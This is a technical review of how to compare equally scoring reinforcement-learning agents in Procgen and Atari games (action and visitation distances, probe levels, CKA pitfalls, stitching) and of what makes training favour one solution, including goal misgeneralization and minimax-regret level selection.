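Papers don't always make the action rule easy to find. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested agents on unseen levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, a family that includes PPO. In nine of them, the line of code that runs the test doesn't specify the rule, so the rule depends on a default or on the training code. Keshari doesn't claim that any published score is wrong, and he didn't check whether the papers used other, unpublished code.

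Six of the eleven report a running average of test episodes collected during training. The agent keeps changing over that period, so the average doesn't describe any single checkpoint.

Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's final checkpoint can also reverse their ranking. An Atari method called CURL appeared to be better than its competitor DER, but Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL's published score was the highest it reached during training, while DER's was its final score. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, DER did far better than CURL.

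Scores also vary with the choice of test levels. Unless a researcher sets a seed, Procgen picks new random levels for each test. Keshari compared his two kinds of network on Heist three times, using the same checkpoints but different levels each time. The p-value for the difference in their sampled scores on unseen levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so a researcher who tested only once could have reported either a significant difference or no significant difference. Keshari therefore fixes the seeds and averages the three results for each agent. He doesn't count them as independent experiments, since they all test the same networks.

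### What a claim of near-equivalence has to state

Someone who calls two agents near-equivalent has to say which checkpoints they tested, on which levels, with which action rule and how many episodes. They also have to give the margin and the interval for the difference, along with the random floor on the same levels. For the first pair of CoinRun agents in the made-up example, a complete claim might read:

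"We tested the final checkpoints of agents A and B on easy levels 1,000 to 1,999, with sampled actions and one episode per level. Both averaged 8.0, and random play averaged 3.3. The 90 per cent interval for the difference was −0.1 to 0.1, within the 0.2 margin we had set beforehand. The agents got different results on 40 of the 1,000 levels."

That claim covers two trained networks. To call their training methods equivalent, the researchers would also have to say how many times they ran each method, give the score of every run, and calculate the interval from the variation between runs.

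## How can the difference between two equally scoring agents be measured?

Two checkpoints with equal return can still differ in the actions they choose, the places they visit, their reactions to altered levels and the activity inside their networks. Researchers can compare each of these with its own measures, but any measure can exaggerate a trivial difference or miss an important one.

### Comparing actions

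The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of states in which both agents have the same most probable action. It works poorly for agents that sample their actions. Suppose that in some state agent A goes left with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49, while agent B goes left with probability 0.49 and right with probability 0.51. The two behave almost identically, but the agreement rate counts this state as a disagreement. If B instead went left with probability 0.99, the state would count as an agreement, even though A goes left only about half the time.

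Total variation distance avoids this by using all the probabilities. In a state s, it is

TV(s) = ½ · Σ |p_A(a|s) − p_B(a|s)|, summed over the actions a

The distance is 0 if the agents give every action the same probability and 1 if no action has a nonzero probability under both agents. In the two cases above it is 0.02 and 0.48.

Buttons with the same effect can inflate this distance. In Miner, three buttons move the player left. If one agent presses them with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and another with (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the distance is ½ · (0.85 + 0.85 + 0) = 0.85, although both agents are certain to move left. Adding the three probabilities together before comparing the agents gives each a probability of 1 for moving left, which reduces the distance to 0.

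Identifying equivalent buttons separately in each state is safer than using one list for the whole game. When Keshari used a single list, his StarPilot agents' greedy score on unseen levels fell from 17.89 to 14.70. The drop was not statistically significant with six agents, but he suspects that some buttons on the list had the same effect during random play and different effects in states that trained agents reach.

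Researchers usually average the distance over many states, and the result depends on which states they use. The same is true of policy entropy. When Keshari measured it for StarPilot agents trained for 25 million steps, it averaged 2.15 over the first 1,024 states of the evaluation but 1.58 over a uniform sample of all the states the agents visited.

The problem is worse with two agents, because they may visit different places. In a hypothetical CoinRun level with an upper and a lower route of equal length, agent A always takes the upper route and agent B takes each route half the time. Their average distance is 0.05 on the upper route, which both have practised, and 0.60 on the lower route, where A never learned what to do. The average is therefore 0.05 over the states A visits and 0.325 over those B visits. Researchers should report both averages, which they can easily calculate by saving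 the images each agent encounters and running both networks on them.

Two agents can behave very differently even when the average distance between them is small. Suppose A never makes a mistake and B jumps into a saw with probability 0.01 at every step. The distance is 0.01 in each state, but B has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps.

### Comparing routes

To compare where two agents go, a researcher can use the state-visitation distribution, which is the share of an agent's time that it spends in each state. For a policy π on one level, it is

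d_π(s) = (expected number of steps in s) / (expected length of an episode)

Total variation distance applies here too, with states in place of actions.

The open 3 by 3 grid shows how this differs from comparing actions. Suppose one agent goes right from the bottom left corner, another goes up, and they would make the same move in every other cell. The first follows the bottom and right edges to the goal, and the second follows the left and top edges. Each visits five cells, and they share only the start and the goal, so their visitation distance is 3/5 = 0.6, although their policies differ in only one cell.

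The agents have to play the same levels. Procgen's levels differ in layout and background, so even a single agent would appear to visit entirely different states on two different sets of levels. The distance between the agents has to be calculated within each level seed and then averaged over the seeds.

An agent that samples its actions varies its route through a level by chance from one episode to the next. A researcher can measure this variation by splitting each agent's episodes on a level into two halves and calculating the distance between the halves. The distance between two agents is informative only if it is clearly larger than the distances within each agent, with the same number of episodes in each comparison.

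The distance also depends on how a state is defined. In BigFish, the other fish keep moving, so if a state includes everything on the screen, an agent that pauses for one step may never again be in the same state as one that did not. Recording only the player's position solves this but discards other information. In Chaser, for example, two agents could go round a loop in opposite directions, spending the same time at each position. Their distance would be 0, although they would collect the orbs in opposite orders.

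For a small task, a model checker can compare the Markov chains that the two policies induce without any sampling, as Gross and colleagues did for their taxi task. All these comparisons apply only to the levels tested.

### Building probe levels

Agents that follow different cues can behave alike on ordinary levels. To tell them apart, a researcher has to build probe levels, in which following each suspected cue leads to a different action.

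Suppose the candidate goals in CoinRun are "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level". A probe level could have the coin on a side platform, away from the route to the end. The agent must be able to reach the coin, because otherwise we couldn't infer its preference from a miss. A control version of each level, with the same platform but the coin in its usual place, shows whether the platform alone changes the agent's behavior.

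The researcher then records two numbers for each agent. Preference is the share of levels in which it reaches the coin before the end, out of those in which it reaches either. Capability is the share in which it reaches either one. Here are made-up results for four agents, each tested on 1,000 probe levels:

| Agent | Reaches coin first | Reaches end first | Reaches neither | Capability | Preference for coin |
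|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 50 | 50 | 95% | 95% |
| B | 60 | 890 | 50 | 95% | 6% |
| C | 480 | 470 | 50 | 95% | 51% |
| D | 90 | 60 | 850 | 15% | 60% |

On a plot with preference on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, agents A and B would be far apart at the same height, which is good evidence that they follow different rules. D would be near the bottom, where preference means little because D fails on most levels and the few it finishes may be unusual. C could be following both cues, or going for the coin only when the coin is close. Plotting its choices against the coin's distance would help distinguish these two possibilities.

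Ramanauskas and Şimşek sorted their maze agents in a similar way, and tests with a green line revealed differences that tests with a red line had not. Probes can reveal only the differences that someone thought to test, and the number of possible tests grows quickly, since even ten candidate cues make 45 pairs.

A partial remedy is to run both agents on thousands of generated levels and examine those where their results differ most. This may suggest a cue that nobody had considered. The researcher should confirm it on new levels, since some of the differences will be due to chance. This method also can't separate cues that always occur together in the generated levels, like the coin and the end wall.

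### Comparing activations

Researchers can look for differences inside the agents' networks without first guessing a cue. They can't compare the networks unit by unit, because the order of the units is arbitrary, so they usually compare how each network groups a set of images.

A popular measure of this is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. The researcher gives the same n images to both networks and records the activations of one layer from each. This produces two tables, X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, the usual linear version is

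CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. If each layer has only one unit, this is the squared correlation between the two units. With more units, CKA is high if pairs of images that are similar according to one layer also tend to be similar according to the other. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Reordering the units, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some units more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property because a measure that ignored every invertible linear change would give the same result for all layers that had linearly independent rows and at least as many units as there were images.

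The sensitivity to stretching can make identical policies look different. Take a layer of 100 units that are uncorrelated and vary equally. In a copy of the network, multiply one unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The copy chooses exactly the same actions, but the CKA between the two layers is

(100 + 99) / (10 · √(10,000 + 99)) ≈ 0.20

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units can likewise push CKA towards zero. Even noise that is irrelevant to the task can lower CKA, according to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025).

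In the best-known criticism of CKA, *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues shifted an image classifier's activations for some of the images in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly fell to about 0, although the same linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90 per cent accuracy. Shifting the activations for a single image had a similar effect if the shift was large enough. Activations far from the rest dominate the calculation, so a few unusual Procgen screens might affect CKA in the same way.

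Davari and colleagues also retrained a classifier to preserve its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. They could make all the layers appear similar or all appear different by CKA, while accuracy fell only from 85.9 per cent to about 85.5. They could also make the chart of CKA values resemble a carrot or a Christmas tree.

High CKA values can also mislead. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a properly trained classifier, one that had memorized random labels, and an untrained one. Images that look alike tend to produce similar activations in almost any network. This could be a serious problem in Procgen, where successive screens are often nearly identical. Comparisons should therefore include an untrained network as a baseline.

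Using too few images also raises CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA tends towards 1, even for unrelated random data, as the number of units grows relative to the number of images. For random noise in two layers of p units each, measured on n images, CKA is roughly p / (p + n). The last convolutional output of the usual Procgen network has 2,048 units, so with 1,024 images, noise alone would give about 0.67. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this.

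Davari and colleagues note that many of these distortions may not occur in a given application. They still recommend using CKA, but together with other measures such as orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that in one study of language and image models, this distance followed changes in the models' outputs more closely than CKA did. It also notes that few studies have examined how networks' internal similarity relates to similarity in their behavior.

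### A comparison with the wrong pairs

Row i of both tables must come from the same image. Keshari broke this rule when he tried to measure how specific each network's features were to its training levels. He compared the network's activations on 1,024 images from training levels with its activations on 1,024 other images from unseen levels. He concluded that the measurement was invalid and published the checks that showed why.

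For FruitBot agents with the IMPALA network, the CKA between images from training levels and images from unseen levels was 0.259 when the images were paired by time step. Two sets of images from training levels, paired the same way, gave 0.251. Shuffling one set to break the pairing reduced both values to about 0.04. CKA therefore depended on how far into an episode each image came, and hardly at all on whether the agent had trained on the level.

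Shuffling also corrected a misleading comparison between networks. The IMPALA network's value was originally 3.44 times the multiscale network's, but only 1.14 times after Keshari divided each network's value by its own shuffled value. The same check is useful when comparing two agents on identical images, where the pairing is valid.

### Measuring what kind of information a network holds

CKA doesn't show what two networks have in common. Garcin and colleagues instead measured how much information a layer's activations Z carry about specific things. Their measure, mutual information, is

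I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) · log[ p(z, y) / (p(z) · p(y)) ]

where Y might be the level being played. If Z identifies which of 200 equally likely levels is on the screen, it carries ln 200 ≈ 5.3 units of information, called nats. If it shows only which half of the levels the current one belongs to, it carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

They measured information about the level, the discounted reward still to come, the action taken between two consecutive screens, and whether two screens were consecutive. For each agent, they took 4,096 time steps from its training levels and estimated the information from the distances between neighbouring points.

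Giving PPO's actor and critic separate networks had its largest effect on the last of these. Compared with the features of a shared network, the actor's carried 96 per cent less information about whether two screens were consecutive, and the critic's carried 324 per cent more. Garcin and colleagues explain this with an imaginary robot that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor's choice depends only on whether the current part is faulty, which reveals nothing about the next one. The critic's estimate depends on how many parts are left, which changes predictably from one step to the next.

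Another measure is how much of the information available in the images each network extracts. Separating the networks reduced the PPO actor's share of the available information about the level from 65 to 52 per cent, but raised it from 70 to 75.5 per cent in phasic policy gradient, where the actor's network also learns to predict values.

Information about the level matters because it limits how far an agent can overfit. Garcin and colleagues prove that the generalization gap in discounted return is at most

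√( 2D² · I(Z; L) / |L| )

where L is the set of training levels, |L| is their number, and values stay between −D/2 and D/2. In CoinRun, values go up to 10, so D is 20. With 200 levels the limit is 2 · √I, or 4.6 points for an actor that identifies every level and 1.7 points for one that carries 0.69 nats. Two agents below the same limit can still have very different gaps.

Two networks can carry the same amount of information about a level but encode different features of it. One might distinguish dark levels from light ones, and the other might distinguish levels with many saws from levels with few. If each distinction splits the levels in half, both networks carry 0.69 nats about the level. Garcin and colleagues compared actors with critics, not agents with the same score. A comparison of equally scoring agents that uses their method should give both agents the same images, because the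 images an agent collects affect the result.

### Joining parts of two agents

Another way to compare two networks, called stitching, is to join the first part of one to the last part of the other and see whether the combination can play. The first part, the encoder, turns an image into activations, and the last part, the controller, turns those into actions.

In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) tried connecting one PPO agent's encoder to another's controller in several Atari games and CarRacing, a driving game seen from above. Connecting them directly failed even when the agents differed only in their training seed, because each controller had learned to use only its own encoder's activations.

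Their solution describes each image by its similarity to a fixed set of reference images, called anchors. If an encoder produces activations x for the current image and a₁, …, a_d for the anchors, the controller receives

z = ( sim(x, a₁), sim(x, a₂), …, sim(x, a_d) )

where "sim" is the cosine of the angle between two sets of activations. Two encoders may use very different activations and still agree on which anchors an image resembles. When the agents had trained with different grass colours, Ricciardi and colleagues needed matching anchors in both colours. They recoloured the images or replayed the same actions from the same random seed. The method let them combine an encoder trained on one grass colour with a controller trained on another driving task. An encoder keeps changing during training, so the anchors' activations drift. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports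 that steadying them with a moving average makes the method work in reinforcement learning, and that stitching then greatly reduces training time.

The agents have to train with anchors from the beginning, so the method can't compare ordinary checkpoints. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) removes this requirement by fitting a map from one trained encoder's activations to another's. Agents stitched together using this map worked in CarRacing. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, they did better than agents stitched without it but much worse than agents trained as a whole.

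None of these experiments used Procgen, where stitching should be easier to set up because two agents trained on the same game can take the same images as input. It would be important to test each agent's controller with the other's encoder. Suppose agent A's encoder detects both the coin and the end wall, while agent B's detects only the wall. B's controller could then work with A's encoder, but A's controller would lack information about the coin if it used B's encoder.

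A successful stitch shows that one encoder supplies the information the other controller needs, in a form the map can translate, but not that the two encoders work in the same way. A very flexible map could do much of the processing itself, so a linear map gives stronger evidence. A map fitted to an untrained encoder provides a baseline. The stitched agent should also play probe levels, since it could succeed on ordinary CoinRun levels without any information about the coin.

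### A procedure for two checkpoints

A researcher with two checkpoints can start with the cheapest comparisons and go on to the internal ones if a question remains.

1. Run both agents on the same unseen levels, with the same action rule, and test whether their returns are equal within a margin chosen beforehand. Passing establishes that they are near-equivalent on levels of that kind.

2. Sample states evenly from both agents' episodes, merge buttons with the same effect, and calculate the average action distance separately for each agent's states. No allowance for random button presses is needed, because the networks give exact probabilities. A large distance establishes that the agents act differently in those states, though the difference may not affect the score. A small one leaves open rare but decisive moments, so it is worth looking at the largest distances as well as the average.

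3. Compare the places they visit, level by level, and compare each agent with itself. A distance well above the agents' distances from themselves establishes that they take different routes, or spend their time differently along the same ones.

4. List the cues that could explain the agents' success, build probe levels and controls, and plot preference against capability. If both agents are capable and their preferences differ, they generalize differently under that alteration. If their preferences match, this rules out a large difference only for the cues tested.

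5. Calculate debiased CKA for several layers on identical images, with shuffled rows and an untrained network as baselines. This can suggest which layers to examine. Neither a high nor a low value establishes whether the agents use the same computation.

6. Change the networks and watch the agents play. Removing a feature, as Hilton and colleagues did with buzzsaws, can establish that an agent relies on it. Stitching in both directions can establish whether each encoder supplies what the other agent's controller needs. If removing matching features causes the same failures in both agents on ordinary and probe levels, that is good evidence that they share that part of their solution, although either network may have other ways of doing the same job.

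## What makes training favour one solution over another?

When several solutions earn the same reward, something other than the reward determines which one an agent learns. It could be the network's starting weights, its design, the experience the agent gathers early in training, or how easily the network can detect each cue on the screen. A designer who wants a particular solution can also deliberately steer training towards it.

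### Starting weights and early luck

Suppose a CoinRun level has two equally good routes, and an untrained agent takes each half the time. In its first ten attempts it happens to take the upper route six times, and it always reaches the coin. The critic hasn't yet learned to predict this reward, so PPO treats all ten attempts as better than expected. It reinforces the upper route more often, so that route's probability rises at the lower route's expense. Once the critic predicts the reward correctly, the advantages fall to about zero and the drift stops. Nothing in the reward restores the even split, although the entropy bonus pushes the agent slightly towards it.

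Practice can turn this accident into a real preference. An agent that mostly takes the upper route gets better at the jumps there, so that route then earns it more reward.

In 2025, two researchers looked for this kind of divergence in eight Atari games: Alien, Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Freeway, KungFuMaster, Pong and Qbert. They trained five PPO agents per game, changing only the training seed, and recorded 30 episodes from each agent after training. They took 5,000 screens per agent, sorted each game's screens into 100 groups of similar images, and used total variation distance to compare how often the agents saw each group.

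In Freeway, all five agents scored between 21.27 and 22.03, and the distances between agents were mostly below 0.1. In KungFuMaster, scores ranged from 3,600 to 37,453, and the worst agent was more than 0.7 from each of the others. Agents that had seen different screens also tended to predict different values and choose different actions when given the same screens.

Most of these differences are between agents of unequal skill, so they are weak evidence about near-equivalent solutions. Qbert and Pong provide better evidence. The three best Qbert agents all reached the same maximum score, but the distance between two of them was 0.83. Pong's scores were also fairly consistent, yet one agent was about 0.6 to 0.8 away from the others.

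For four of the games, the researchers also trained five new agents from identical starting weights. Qbert scores still ranged from 800 to 4,050, while Freeway scores stayed close together. Chance during play is therefore enough to make agents diverge, even when they start from the same weights. Starting weights can matter too. The taxi networks that Gross and colleagues trained all learned from the same examples but still ranked their inputs differently.

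The Atari results don't establish that seeing different screens causes differences in skill. An agent that can't beat a certain enemy in KungFuMaster never reaches the later screens, so poor play also limits what an agent sees. The researchers recorded agents only after training, so they couldn't tell whether the differences in screens or in skill came first. They also tested only PPO, with five agents per game. Agents may diverge less in Procgen, since its generator keeps putting them into different levels.

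### Cues that are easy to read

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn to run to the end of a CoinRun level because this is easier than learning to look for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests more directly how ease of learning affects which solution agents learn. In one of its games, Cheese on a Dish, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which lies on a dish in most training mazes. The network receives a stack of grids instead of a colour image. One grid marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, and one or more identical grids mark the dish.

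With a single dish grid, agents were fairly likely to go for the cheese, even when few training mazes had separated it from the dish. Extra copies of the dish grid made agents trained in the ordinary way much more likely to go for the dish.

A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a unit sums its weighted inputs and is trained to output 0.7 at the goal, where the cheese supplies one input and the dish six, all equal to 1. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent changes all seven equally, and each ends at 0.1. When the cheese and the dish appear in different places after training, the unit outputs 0.6 for the dish and 0.1 for the cheese. In a Procgen game, an object that is large or bright in several colour channels may have a similar advantage.

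Network design also influences what agents learn, as Cobbe and colleagues showed by comparing two networks on CoinRun. The preference for the end of the level seems less sensitive to design, since Shah and colleagues found it with a different network.

### Why a few altered levels may not be enough

A designer who wants agents to pursue the cheese can add mazes where the cheese and the dish are in different places. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls such levels distinguishing, and defines them by comparing the true goal with a proxy goal, an unintended goal that leads to the same behaviour in most of training. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal.

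Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that plays the other levels perfectly and gets nothing in the distinguishing ones loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the best possible average, say within ε of it. If α ≤ ε, training can end with an agent that follows the proxy goal everywhere. When a share β of the levels in a new setting are C-distinguishing, such an agent can fall more than β·C short of the best return there. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but doesn't establish how likely training is to find it.

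The proposed remedy is to judge policies by their regret instead. If V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, its regret is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum over all policies π′

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Here is a made-up example with 100 mazes, in each of which the best possible return is 1:

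| Agent | Return in each of 99 ordinary mazes | Return in 1 distinguishing maze | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the dish | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Goes to the cheese, a little clumsily | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Average return favours the agent that goes to the dish, and minimax regret favours the one that goes to the cheese.

By a second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible is also within ε of the best return on every mix of the same levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mix of levels.

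This guarantee requires that distinguishing levels are available for training, the reward in them reflects the true goal, and the search for high-regret levels works. An imperfect search weakens the guarantee in proportion to its error. The agent must also see everything relevant. In Ninja, the mushroom can be off screen at the start, so there may be no policy with zero regret in every level, and only a weaker guarantee applies.

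Choosing training levels by regret avoids impossible mazes, because regret is zero in a maze that nobody could solve. When the researchers instead chose the levels where the agent scored lowest in one of their maze games, about 80 per cent of the chosen levels were impossible to solve, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels. The agents learned too little to do well even in ordinary mazes.

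### How rare the levels could be

The researchers wrote three maze games modelled on the altered Procgen games of Langosco and colleagues, but these are not part of the Procgen suite. Every maze is 13 by 13 squares, with randomly placed walls, and the network receives yes-or-no grids instead of pixels.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere |
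| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

All agents used PPO and a network based on IMPALA, but they got their training levels in different ways. Domain randomization, the standard method, draws levels at random from a fixed mix. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥) estimates the agent's regret on randomly drawn levels, stores up to 4,096 of those with high regret, and trains only on stored levels. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited levels if the agent's regret on them is high.

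Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return. In one version, the researchers estimated this as the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. In another, a program calculated the exact maximum, which is seldom practical in more complex games.

Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the original mix. With domain randomization, agents generally pursued the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until their share reached about 10 per cent. In Cheese on a Dish, 1 per cent was enough to steer agents away from the wrong goal. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels had greatly reduced the failure.

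All the regret-based methods worked in Cheese in the Corner at 1 per cent, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games even at 0.001 per cent. The agents that failed could still play the games, since they did well in ordinary levels and reached the proxy goal in distinguishing ones.

The share of distinguishing levels seems to matter as well as their number. Training for 200 million steps in batches of 256 mazes covers about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1 per cent, an agent trained by domain randomization would meet about 16,000 distinguishing mazes, which wasn't enough in Cheese in the Corner. Longer training helped a little in Cheese on a Dish, where agents trained at a share of 0.1 per cent gradually stopped following the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization didn't match what most regret-based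 methods achieved in 200 million.

The regret-based methods also had problems. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate the best return from past play. Chests are rare in that game's distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom got a high return there by luck. The estimate was therefore too low, which made the agent's regret look smaller than it was. PLR⊥ with the same kind of estimate was the least reliable of the regret-based methods overall. Maps of where agents succeeded in Cheese in the Corner showed blind spots, positions where an otherwise successful agent failed to reach the cheese. Regret-based training also took about twice as long, because the agent had to play extra episodes to measure its regret.

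When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, PLR⊥ had none to replay. The main version of ACCEL couldn't create any either, because its edits never moved the cheese away from the corner or the dish. A version that allowed such edits could prevent the failure even from this starting point.

### Learning from altered levels without a reward

These methods all need a reward in the altered levels. ACE (algorithm for concept extrapolation) uses images from those levels without any reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained agents in *CoinRun* for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels. The ACE agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly moving right, and saved the images from its first 50 steps.

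ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for taking the coin. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each function and chose the intended function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on altered levels, with that function as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two functions.

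Armstrong and colleagues don't explain how ACE finds the two functions, but they relate it to methods for finding different explanations of the same data. One of these, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs that must all fit the labelled examples, and penalizes related answers on new, unlabelled ones. In CoinRun, two such outputs could differ on an image with the coin far from the end of the level.

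| Agent | Altered levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

With 50,000 test levels, the standard error of each trained agent's result is about 0.2 percentage points. But Armstrong and colleagues give only one result per method, so we don't know how much retraining would change the results. The agent that only moves right runs into the coin in more than half the levels. The standard agent closes 8 per cent of the gap between that agent's score and a perfect score, and the ACE agent closes 36 per cent.

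The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had jumped over, which suggests it was looking for the coin. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the results don't separate deaths from coins it ignored. A useful control would be a standard agent given the same 100,000 extra steps with the real reward. If that agent also scored about 72 per cent, ACE's remaining failures would probably come from lack of practice rather than a wrong idea of the goal.

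Two of the researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, have a financial interest in ACE because they founded Aligned AI, the company that developed it. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that the company had a patent pending and had raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. His article compares the results with those of an agent "performing random actions", but that agent always moved right, which is a much stronger strategy in CoinRun than acting randomly. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't reproduce it from the published description, and no independent test of the CoinRun result appears to be available.

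### Knowing what to vary

Adding training levels helps an agent learn the intended goal only if the new levels separate features that occurred together in the old ones. Searching all of CoinRun's level seeds for high-regret levels wouldn't help, because the coin is at the end of the level in every one. A programmer first has to change the game so that the coin's position varies, as Langosco et al. and Shah et al. did.

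Changing many features at random and looking for high regret may reveal which wrong goal the agent has learned, so the programmer doesn't need to know it in advance. But the programmer does have to include the relevant feature among those that can change. ACE requires less foresight because it only needs images from the altered game, but somebody still has to obtain those images before the agent's mistakes become serious.

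Each change also resolves only some of the ambiguity. An agent trained with the coin in random places has to look for it, but may recognize it by colour, shape or both. The designer could add blue coins and yellow gems to separate colour from shape, but would then have to decide which of them should earn a reward, because the game's original reward doesn't cover these objects.

### One solution or several?

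There is a good case for aiming at one solution if the designer knows the intended goal and can reward it in altered levels, because agents that pursue other goals are then wrong. Keeping several agents also means testing each one separately, and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one.

Keeping several solutions makes more sense when the designer can't yet tell which is right. The ensemble that Ghosh and colleagues built generally did better on unseen levels than ordinary PPO, and the prudent ACE agent benefited somewhat from pursuing two possible goals at once. The system can also treat disagreement as a warning, and stop to ask a person if one agent heads for the coin and another for the end of the level.

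Combining agents badly can lose these benefits, as the majority vote did with eight jobs in Gross and colleagues' taxi task. Retraining with new seeds may also produce too little variety, because a handful of runs can easily miss a rare solution. All ten of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents behaved alike, so an ensemble of such agents would probably run past the coin together, and the designer would get no warning from disagreement among them.
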